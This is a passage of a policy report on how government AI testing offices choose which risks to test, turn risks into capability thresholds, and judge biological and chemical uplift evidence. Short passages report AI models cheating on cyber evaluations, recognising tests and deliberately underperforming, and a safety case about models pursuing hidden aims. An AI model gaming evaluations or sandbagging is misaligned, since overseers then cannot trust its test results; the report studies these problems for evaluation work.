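With three areas, each gets four weeks and the chance is 63% in each. With twelve areas, each gets one week and the chance drops to 22%. The narrow plan is better if the three chosen areas hold more than about 35% of all expected harm (probability times size), because it catches 63% of the expected harm in those three areas, while the broad plan catches 22% of the total.

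The 35% threshold is fairly low. If all twelve areas were equally dangerous, any three would account for 25% of the expected harm. Three areas would account for 35% if each were only about 1.6 times as dangerous as each of the other nine. Someone can therefore favour a narrow list and still believe that most of the danger lies outside it.

The office does not have to divide its time equally, of course. Give each area a weight *w*, its share of expected harm. The best plan moves time between areas until one more hour would be worth the same in every area that gets any time at all. Under the formula above, an area with weight *w* should then get

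*b* = 4 ln(*w*/*c*) weeks if *w* is greater than *c*, and nothing otherwise.

Here *c* is a cut-off weight, set so that the weeks add up to twelve. A serious risk can get no testing time if even the first hour would do more good spent on another risk.

Suppose three areas hold 20% of the expected harm each, and the other nine share the remaining 40%, or about 4.4% each. The cut-off is then 7.4%, so the nine smaller areas get no testing time. Now suppose the three main areas hold only 40% in total, which leaves about 6.7% for each of the nine. The cut-off drops to 6.2%, and the best plan gives about three weeks to each main area and a day and a half to each of the others. This plan catches 25.9% of the expected harm, compared with 25.3% for a plan that leaves out the nine, so in this example the brief checks are worth doing but add only 0.6 percentage points.

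The cut-off falls as the budget grows. In the example with weights of 20% and 4.4%, the smaller areas are worth testing once the office has more than 18 person-weeks. The argument for a narrow list is therefore strongest for an office with a small budget. A list that suits CAISI at $15 million a year could be too short for UK AISI, even if both governments agreed on how dangerous each risk is.

#### False alarms

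Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of reporting a danger that isn't there, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% with four tests and 64% with twenty. Twenty tests produce an average of one false alarm per model, and somebody has to drop other work during a 30-day access period to investigate it.

How much false alarms matter depends on how long it takes to repeat a test. If the testers repeat every positive test once and believe only a double positive, the chance of a false alarm from twenty tests drops back to about 5%. A harmless model would need about one extra test on average. The second test must be independent, since a badly written question will produce the same false alarm twice, and some real dangers will fail to show up on the repeat. False alarms are therefore a small problem for automated question sets,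 which take hours to rerun, but a much larger one for laboratory trials, which could take months to repeat.

### Four objections to a narrow list

The table below changes one of the toy model's assumptions at a time to show how much the conclusion depends on each. The last column gives the share of expected harm that three areas must account for before focusing on them beats dividing testing equally among all twelve.

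| Assumption | Chance per area with three areas | Chance per area with twelve areas | Share the three must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63% | 22% | 35% |
| Each week of work achieves four times as much | 98% | 63% | 64% |
| Half of all work helps every area equally | 86% | 80% | 93% |
| Each area needs a week of preparation first | 53% | 0% | Any share at all |

**Automated tests make it easier to cover more risks.** Once an office has written a set of questions and a program to grade the answers, it can run them on every new model with little additional work. It can also use tests written by others. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks for government agencies, through a partnership with CAISSI, the new name for CAISI. If automation made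 each week of work four times as productive, or the budget grew fourfold, three areas would need to account for 64% of the expected harm to justify ignoring the rest.

However, UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget evaluations can understate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A cheap scan of twelve areas could therefore give false reassurance in all twelve. Automation also helps less with elicitation and with checking results. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

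It is also unclear how long a test stays useful. The Institute for Progress expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates. Ball wrote that the best models beat new evaluations so quickly that people commonly said the field was in crisis. Ball seems closer to the truth about exam-style tests, which stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. A practical test on a real network may last longer, because testers can make the network harder to attack.

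Secure computers, access agreements and software for running AI agents are useful for testing any risk. Offices can also share the work. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If half of all testing work helped every area equally, offices would have little reason to focus on fewer areas (see the 93% in the table).

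That row overstates the case for testing more risks, because it treats general work as a full substitute for specialist work. Better agent software will not help a tester judge whether a model's advice about a failed cell culture was any good. The real figure for an office is probably between 35% and 93%, depending on how much of its staff's time goes into common tools. An office could work out its own figure by tracking staff hours, and that would be a better guide to how many risks to test than general statements about focus.

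The weights are guesses, because nobody knows what share of expected harm comes from biological weapons or from hacking. Advocates of a narrow list also disagree about what belongs on it. Brookings counts persuasive disinformation among the real risks and dismisses out-of-control AI as a distraction. Ball, by contrast, wants serious study of catastrophic risks and alignment, and thinks misinformation helped to ruin the old definition.

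Still, even a fairly unreliable ranking can be useful. If the three chosen areas account for 60% of the expected harm, the narrow plan catches 38% of the total, compared with 22% for the broad plan. If the ranking is worthless and the three areas account for only 25%, the narrow plan catches 16%. If those are the only two possibilities, an office should choose the narrow plan as long as it is at least 29% confident in its ranking.

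This calculation covers only one round of testing. An office that ignores nine areas this year will learn nothing about them, so its weights will be no better next year. Over time, a wrong ranking can therefore do more damage than the 6-point loss in a single round. Rotating a small amount of testing through the neglected areas is probably sensible, even though those hours are not worth it in the short run in the toy model.

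**Unexpected abilities appear in areas nobody tested.** Broad testing with a fixed list only partly solves this problem, because even a list of twelve will leave out an ability that nobody imagined. Open-ended exploration addresses the problem better. If the office in the toy model set aside one of its twelve weeks for testers to try whatever seemed interesting, the chance of finding a danger in each of the three main areas would fall from 63% to 60%, a small loss in exchange for some protection against surprises.

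Testing a single area closely can also reveal things that testers weren't looking for. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which taught its testers something about how far they could trust the scores. But cyber tests are unlikely to produce chance findings about biology.

### Has anyone seen dilution happen?

At first sight, comparing the UK and US offices weakens the case for focus. UK AISI works on a wider range of subjects than CAISI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on safeguards, loss of control, societal impacts and open-source models, and it has published large persuasion experiments in *Science*. It also seems to find more in the areas both offices care about. The technical reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according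 to Transformer.

Comparing the British institute with CAISI doesn't show whether breadth weakens an office's core work. The British institute covers more risks and still seems to do better, but it has several times the money and more than three times the staff, so it could do better even if breadth weakened its core work a good deal. CAISI may also have reported problems that the companies did not publish. The comparison does suggest that resources matter a great deal.

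Other evidence is just as indirect. The old US institute can't serve as an example of dilution because it tested only three or four areas per model. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders can't check whether its tests got deeper after its mission changed. When an office misses a dangerous ability, the public usually doesn't find out unless somebody later uses that ability.

An experiment could measure the effect. Researchers would prepare several models with known dangerous abilities, some of them hidden, and give the same set to several testing teams. Each team would have the same budget, but some would cover three areas and others twelve. The researchers would then count how many abilities each team found. This would cost far less than building a secure facility, and it would replace the invented curve in the toy model with a measured one. Until someone runs the experiment,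 the dilution argument rests on common sense about workloads, which is a reasonable basis for a cautious policy but not for confident claims about how many risks are too many.

### The harms that dropped out in 2025

Most of the public argument about focus has been about names. When the British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", critics took this as a decision to stop caring about some harms. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) described the new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were explicitly out of scope.

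The Center for AI Policy accepted that people could debate the merits of the dropped work on bias. It worried more about AI systems that fail without any attacker, for instance while helping to run a water system or an electricity grid. It wrote that focusing only on misuse would be like worrying only about the pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane.

Others thought safety and security would be hard to separate. Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that overly rigid definitions could backfire and that problems on the "bias side" could quickly get out of control (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*). Some flaws fall into both categories. For example, a translation model that handles one dialect of Arabic badly is unfair to some of a call centre's customers, and it could cause an intelligence agency to miss a warning. Sestito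 also doubted that the new names would change much, because he thought earlier efforts had been largely ineffective.

Almost two years later, the critics look partly right, because bias is no longer in the British institute's remit. But the institute still studies loss of control and societal impacts, so it has not limited itself to harms with a human perpetrator. Its original security remit was also broader than the word "security" suggests, since it included fraud, which fails the severity test in OpenAI's framework.

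In the United States, some of the work on bias was already being done elsewhere. Brookings notes that since 2017 NIST has tested face recognition systems for accuracy across sex, age and race. However, that programme doesn't cover a chatbot that screens job applicants. When one office stops testing for a harm, it matters a great deal whether another has the staff and legal power to take it up, and the 2025 announcements included little about this.

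### Unreliable AI in the armed forces

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, make a different criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that capability evaluations have displaced ordinary safety engineering, making countries less secure. They are concerned with general-purpose models that armed forces use to analyse intelligence, support decisions or identify targets. Such a model might mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher even if it has no dangerous knowledge of biology.

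In safety engineering, society first settles how much risk it will accept from such a system, ideally through elected representatives and regulators. Engineers then work out how the system could fail in one specific use and collect evidence that the remaining risk is below the accepted level. In the strictest of the standard classes that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Capability evaluations have no comparable target, and they examine a model in general rather than in a particular job. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular design against the requirements for its type.

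Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, for taking a capability-based approach instead of starting from established military safety practice. They contrast this with a warning from the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". They also reject putting security threats before safety hazards, because the two interact. A commercial model inside a military system gives an adversary new ways to steal data or tamper with the system, and the result may be a strike on the wrong target.

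An unreliable targeting system is a national security risk, and a government that tested only for misuse would miss it. Khlaaf and Myers West want a different kind of test, one tied to each use, because they think nobody can establish that a model is safe in general. Their argument therefore does not support a longer list of capability evaluations, and adding "reliability" as a thirteenth area at CAISI would not satisfy them.

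Reliability tests also take a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Engineers can reduce that number by analysing how the system works inside, but this is difficult with current AI models. An office with a few dozen staff could not run such tests for every military use and also check new models for hacking ability within a month. The dilution argument is therefore a reason to assign reliability testing to the armed forces, with independent checks, rather than skip it.

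### A narrow office or a narrow government?

Participants in the debate often conflate the claim that a particular testing office should concentrate on a few risks with the claim that the government as a whole should. Scarce specialists and short access periods support the claim about the office much more than the claim about the government, which can hire different people for different harms.

Ball himself thought that evaluations in general focused too much on a small set of catastrophic risks and on broad skills such as mathematics. In the longer term he wanted the US institute to broaden its work and help the rest of the economy measure whether AI systems do their jobs properly. His example was a hospital that wants to automate its paperwork. Its technology chief has many questions about reliability, but the regulator's guidance amounts to an instruction to do a good job and write a report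 about it. Ball expected the institute to publish tools and guidelines, and perhaps pay for some tests, so that private organisations could build the rest.

One reader disagreed in the comments below the essay, arguing that focused organisations were more likely to succeed and that existing regulators should pay for the tests in their own fields, except in industries critical to national security. A hospital regulator already knows which errors in a medical record can kill a patient, and an AI office would take years to learn this. But regulators may not know how to test an AI model and would probably still need Ball's tools and guidelines, so the two proposals are fairly compatible.

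Britain has moved towards this kind of division. The package HM Treasury announced in October 2026 gives £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, which includes a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £70 million goes to a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £10 million a year goes to research on how AI will change jobs. None of this requires UK AISI's hacking specialists to work on labour economics. UK AISI also extends its reach by funding outside researchers, with more than £15 million in grants.

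If the work is divided, agencies other than CAISI and UK AISI may not get access to a model until its public release. That delay is often acceptable for a slow harm such as bias in hiring, but less so for a risk that is both sudden and outside the testing office's expertise. An agency that already joins CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce could use its own specialists and budget to examine an unreleased model for a risk that CAISI does not cover, without taking up a week of CAISI's staff time.

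## How is a chosen risk turned into a capability threshold?

After a testing office chooses a risk, it has to decide how capable a model must be before anyone acts. Analysts usually work backwards from an attack. They write a threat model, identify the step where most would-be attackers now fail, and describe the ability that would get them past it. Then they choose a test as a proxy for that ability, set the score that triggers an alert, and state what happens when a model reaches that score.

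Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through most of these steps for one threat, a person or very small group trying to start an epidemic. Such an attack is hard because the attacker must find a pathogen that would spread, make it in a laboratory, and get the materials and work for months without attracting attention. An AI model could make the laboratory work easier by teaching a beginner practical skills and helping them work out what went wrong. Righetti's proxy test for this is a three-month laboratory trial with science and engineering graduates. A model reaches the threshold if its help raises the share who succeed by 10 percentage points.

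Developers usually respond to a risk in two stages, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A model that reaches the capability threshold could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want developers to set a measurable standard for the safeguards too, and to pause if they can't meet it. Anthropic responded to the risks of its September 2026 model by releasing it in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version, has additional safeguards against some biology and hacking tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

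The method simplifies real attacks. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single step stops everyone. In an invented example, attackers face three obstacles, one of them laboratory work, and each stops 90% of those who reach it. Only 0.1% of attackers get past all three. If a model helps half of those who reach the laboratory obstacle get past it, the overall success rate rises to 0.5%. If it does the same at a second obstacle, the rate rises to 2.5%. An office that tests each of a model's abilities separately could therefore miss how dangerous two of them are together.

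### How much added harm is too much?

Righetti could as easily have chosen 5 or 20 percentage points as 10, so the number needs some justification. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the first full account of how such a number could be derived. They start with a risk threshold, for example a limit on how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They then use a risk model to work out which abilities would break the limit, and those become the capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because they concern the harm itself, but harder to assess reliably. They therefore recommend using risk estimates to set capability thresholds and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds.

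The simplest risk model is a multiplication:

added harm per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

To continue the invented example, suppose that ten groups attempt an attack each year, a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and each success kills 10,000 people. The added harm is 10 × 0.004 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths a year. This is an average, and in about 19 years out of 20 no attack would succeed.

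If the government's limit is 100 added deaths a year, the chance of success may rise by only 0.1 percentage point, from 0.1% to 0.2%. With the other two obstacles unchanged, that happens when the share of attackers who get past the laboratory obstacle goes from 10% to 20%. The limit on deaths has now become something testers can check, namely a rise of 10 percentage points in a laboratory trial. (The match with Righetti's figure is a coincidence of the invented numbers.)

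The answer depends heavily on the guess about deaths:

| Deaths per successful attack | Added deaths a year if success rises to 0.5% | Rise in overall success allowed by the limit | Rise allowed at the laboratory obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 1 percentage point | Any: removing the obstacle completely adds only 90 deaths |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
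| 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.01 percentage point | 1 percentage point |

If each attack kills 1,000 people, the laboratory ability needs no threshold. If each kills 100,000, the threshold is a rise from 10% to 11%, and a trial would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to detect that rise reliably. A tenfold error in the estimated death toll is quite possible, since Righetti's own 90% range for deaths in such an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

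The short formula also assumes that a model changes only the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates this effect from "volume uplift", where attackers launch more attacks, and "target uplift", where they can go after larger or better-defended victims. The full calculation multiplies attempts, success rate and harm per successful attack, then subtracts the result without the model from the result with it. If the model in the example also doubled the number of attempts to 20, the added harm would be 900 deaths a year instead of 400. A laboratory trial can't measure the increase in attempts, because the volunteers' performance doesn't show how many more terrorists would try.

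*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove its safeguards. If restricting access to approved users had a factor of 0.2 (again invented), the 400 expected deaths would fall to 80, which is under the limit, even though the model is as capable as before.

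#### Estimates with real data

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of calculation into a six-step procedure. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each one into quantities they can estimate, and work out the risk without AI. They then pick indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts to estimate, as a range, how a given score would change each quantity, and combine the answers in thousands of random simulations. The result might be 90% confidence that a model with a certain score would lead to more than $1 billion in damage a year. Such a claim has the advantage of being testable. If analysts predict ten times as much damage and the yearly totals barely move, they know they need to revise the risk model.

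Righetti's estimates show how wide the ranges can be. Righetti estimated that if a model reached the laboratory threshold and a similar one for planning an attack, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000.

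Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds for all developers and concluded that the biological evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. Righetti's ranges seem to support this conclusion, because an estimate that spans a factor of 250 can show which assumptions matter most but is a weak basis for a legal limit.

Cybercrime leaves more data, but even the amount of harm without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound because many victims never report a crime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that new evidence about one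 updates the others. These would make the uncertainty easier to handle but wouldn't supply the missing data.

Thresholds are easier to set in other industries. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support that number with long records of how parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that AI developers have little historical data and may face new kinds of failure.

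As a result, most developers have written capability thresholds without a clear risk threshold behind them. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer put its threshold in the right place. Governments haven't settled the matter either, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

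The wording of a threshold also affects when it applies. Anterola and colleagues compared OpenAI's High threshold for hacking with the one in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework. OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's is based on whether a model helps with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's if defenders were likely to stop most of the attacks. OpenAI's threshold is easier to test, but Google DeepMind's is closer to what a government cares about.

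### Why the alert comes before the threshold

Testing takes time, and so does building safeguards. If a developer starts only when a model reaches the threshold, the model will be past it before the safeguards are ready. The alert therefore has to come earlier, and simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how much earlier:

alert level ÷ threshold = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the measured ability doubles every four months, and testing and preparing safeguards take six months in total. Testing would then have to start by the time models reach 2^(−6/4), or about 35%, of the threshold. Models at 35% in January would reach the threshold in July, just as the safeguards became ready.

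The delay is six months only if someone notices the alert at once. If the office tests only every three months, a model could pass the alert level the day after a test, so the delay could be up to nine months and the office must set the alert level at 21% of the threshold. If the testers also tend to bring out only half of a model's real ability, they need to halve that level, to roughly a tenth of the threshold.

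The calculation works only for abilities that can double, such as the length of a task that a model can complete. An exam score of 60% can't double. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but new models sometimes bring a large jump. If a developer's next model is four times as capable as its last, it can go from 30% of the threshold to 120%, and an alert set at 35% gives no advance warning. Testing during training helps catch such jumps. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever *effective compute* doubled, while Anthropic's allowed a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

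With a wide margin, many models will set off the alert long before they are dangerous, and withholding all of them would be hard to justify. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a hypothetical government AI project, suggests requiring staff to report an ability well before it would force a pause. The same arrangement would suit a testing office. At 35%, it could order deeper tests and ask the developer to prepare safeguards, but wait until the threshold itself to restrict release.

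### What a test result can show

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common ways to judge whether a model is near a threshold. A *relative* assessment compares the model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. This costs little and works well for a weaker model, but it can't show that a model is safe if it outscores all its predecessors. A *bottleneck* assessment checks whether the model has one ability that attackers lack, and its conclusion depends on experts choosing the right bottleneck. A *threat simulation* has people or models carry out much of a harmless imitation of the attack. It relies less on guesses about the bottleneck but takes much more time and money.

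A model can pass a dangerous-capability test without being dangerous, usually because the test task is easier than the real one. An exam question about a failed experiment contains all the relevant facts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory may lack the unwritten practical knowledge needed to notice what went wrong or describe it. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named such knowledge as one reason AI's contribution to biology is so hard to measure. They also saw a growing gap between what anyone can demonstrate about a model's performance and what the most advanced systems can do in practice.

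A model can also fail the test and still be dangerous, most simply because the testers did not draw out its full capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. A model that deliberately does badly is especially hard to catch because its answers may look like honest mistakes.

#### Tests that models have outgrown

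A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish the models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found high or very high saturation in 29. A benchmark can be saturated even when the best models score below full marks, for instance if some of the questions are faulty.

A saturated test can still rule out a weak model. A model that fails an easy virology exam probably can't coach anyone through laboratory work. But once every new model does well on the exam, a high score no longer distinguishes a model that knows the material from one that could help someone cause harm. The office has then lost its easiest way to rule models out, and has to write a harder exam or move to trials and expert judgement.

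Old tests may still be useful after models have saturated them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined full transcripts of models' work instead of their final scores, and found that judging the transcripts in pairs predicted performance on harder tasks better than the saturated scores did. However, the method systematically underestimated the reasoning models of early 2025, which were then a new kind of model. That is a serious weakness for a safety test, because an office most needs a warning when a new kind of model appears.

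### From "below the line" to "we can't rule it out"

When models were weaker, developers could often report that a model was clearly below a threshold, and sometimes they still can. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and was not close to replacing its research staff. As models improve, they start to pass the easier tests, leaving only a few hard tests and expert opinion as evidence. Testers may then be unable to show whether the model has the dangerous ability.

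Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a clean result on the same test can leave experts less sure that a more capable model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches 70% of models that have the ability and never raises a false alarm. Before testing an early model, experts think there is a 20% chance that it has the ability. If the test doesn't detect it, that chance falls to 7%. For a later, more capable model, they start at 60%, and the same result lowers the chance only to 31%.

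Whether 31% is low enough depends on the possible harm. In the earlier example, a model with the ability would cause 400 expected deaths a year, and the limit was 100, so the office should act once the chance that a model has the ability exceeds 25%. It would clear the early model and restrict the later one. When the harm is large, being unable to rule out an ability is a reasonable trigger for safeguards, even if the model probably doesn't have it.

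The office can do much of this arithmetic before it runs the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula for how far a clean benchmark result can support a claim of safety, so that a laboratory can improve a weak design beforehand. For a clean result to bring the later model in the example down to 5%, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models. If nobody believes the test is that sensitive, a clean result won't settle the question.

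Anthropic already treats its Claude Mythos 5.1 model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, so its tests concentrated on a higher threshold. They examined whether the model could replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model could not.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, judged this probably right but found the evidence thin. Most of it came from human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may have understated its ability. Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for the higher threshold since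 May 2026, and it reported no outside assessment of these risks. The reviewers expected this level of testing to be too shallow for more powerful models.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. This is probably a more honest way to handle borderline cases, but it makes the company's decisions harder to predict because no single result forces it to act.

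### One line, several levels or a written argument

Some developers set thresholds at several graded levels rather than at a single cutoff, and some researchers want a written argument that the model is safe.

| Approach | What the decision depends on | What the evaluator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | Whether the model has reached one level of ability | A test that works well near the line, and a reason for drawing it there |
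| Graded levels | Which of several bands the model falls into | Tests that stay informative over the whole range, and a reason for each boundary |
| Structured safety argument | Whether a set of linked claims holds up | Evidence for each claim, a search for counterarguments, and a judgement of the whole |

A single threshold is the easiest to enforce, but it treats models just above and just below it very differently, and tests are rarely precise enough to tell those models apart. Graded levels allow a more gradual response. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Meta's framework rated a model's risk as moderate, high or critical, taking into account how the company planned to release it. Murray and colleagues describe a more detailed scheme by other researchers, with ten risk levels based on the severity and likelihood of harm. Its levels span whole orders of magnitude, which suits estimates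 that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But someone still has to decide which safeguards each level requires, and where to draw the line between levels is as open to dispute as a single threshold.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research proposed a structured way to turn a risk into a threshold. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a *national security case*, an argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. To argue this for hacking, the developer might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. The developer would have to back that claim with test results.

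The security case would remain in use after release. Any event that weakened one of its claims would count as an incident, even if nobody was harmed, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate the cause and require developers to improve their security. A capability threshold alone has no such mechanism. If a hobbyist finds a way to double a model's hacking ability a month after release, a claim in the security case will visibly fail even though the old test score hasn't changed.

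This approach demands the most of the evaluator. If a conclusion rests on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each claim to have about a 99.5% chance of being true. The claims usually aren't independent either, because one problem, such as a model deliberately doing badly on tests, can undermine several at once.

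*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one such argument, in which Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims of its own. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases against important parts of the argument. In one, they objected that the company hadn't ruled out deliberate underperformance by the model, that some tests covered too little, and that others overlapped more than their number suggested. They also held that behavioural tests alone can't give enough assurance for a high-stakes release when nobody can see how the model works inside.

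Under Ortega's proposal, the developer writes the full security case, which an office like CAISI could hardly do for each model in 30 days. The office could use a simple alert level to decide which models need a case, then spend its time testing the most important claims. It would still need enough specialists to recognise weak arguments and the legal power to require stronger ones.

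## Which biological and chemical capabilities matter most, and what have tests shown?

Biological weapons top most lists of AI risks because an engineered disease could spread from a small release to millions of people, and few people can make one today. Developers test in particular whether a model can help someone with basic training reproduce a known biological or chemical threat, and whether it can help experts create a worse one. There is much less laboratory evidence than evidence from written tests, and the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

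### Why biology comes first

A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so harming many more people takes far more of the chemical and a way to spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. A contagious pathogen, however, copies itself, so even a small release can harm a very large number of people.

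The scarcity of skilled people probably matters as much as the possible death toll. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would want to start an epidemic and 10,000 people have the skill. The expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to 10 million people, it would be 10. (This assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to want an epidemic.)

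Skill is only one obstacle. CSIS points out that AI cannot supply biological materials or replace physical experiments. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders and customers. The US government published a framework for this screening in 2023, but an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, which implies that better defences can lower the risk even while models improve. Britain's spending on defences includes up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments for a new laboratory, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

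### A known threat or a worse one

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds that cover both biology and chemistry. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, and it updated CB-2 in August in its *Risk Report* (2026).

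| | Reproducing a known threat | Creating a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High (OpenAI), CB-1 (Anthropic) | Critical (OpenAI), CB-2 (Anthropic) |
| People to recruit for a trial | Beginners | Rare specialists |
| Comparison group | Beginners with the internet | Specialists with their usual tools |
| Success in the trial | Completing a harmless task with a known answer | Producing a new design that nobody can safely test in full |
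| Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

A model's results can depend on whether a trial recruits beginners or experts. A model that explains standard methods might help beginners a great deal but add nothing to what a professor already knows. A program that designs proteins might be very useful to the professor but useless to a beginner who can't interpret its output, so an office that recruits only beginners would miss that risk.

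Expert trials are much harder to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that specialists are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for research nobody has done before, and the work needs closer oversight. This is becoming a problem because a model that has reached the novice threshold needs testing against the expert threshold, where the evidence is weakest. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has already reached the novice threshold.

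### Written tests and planning trials

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well novices did on biology tasks with help from AI models. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer tasks, each with either AI or only the internet. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%.

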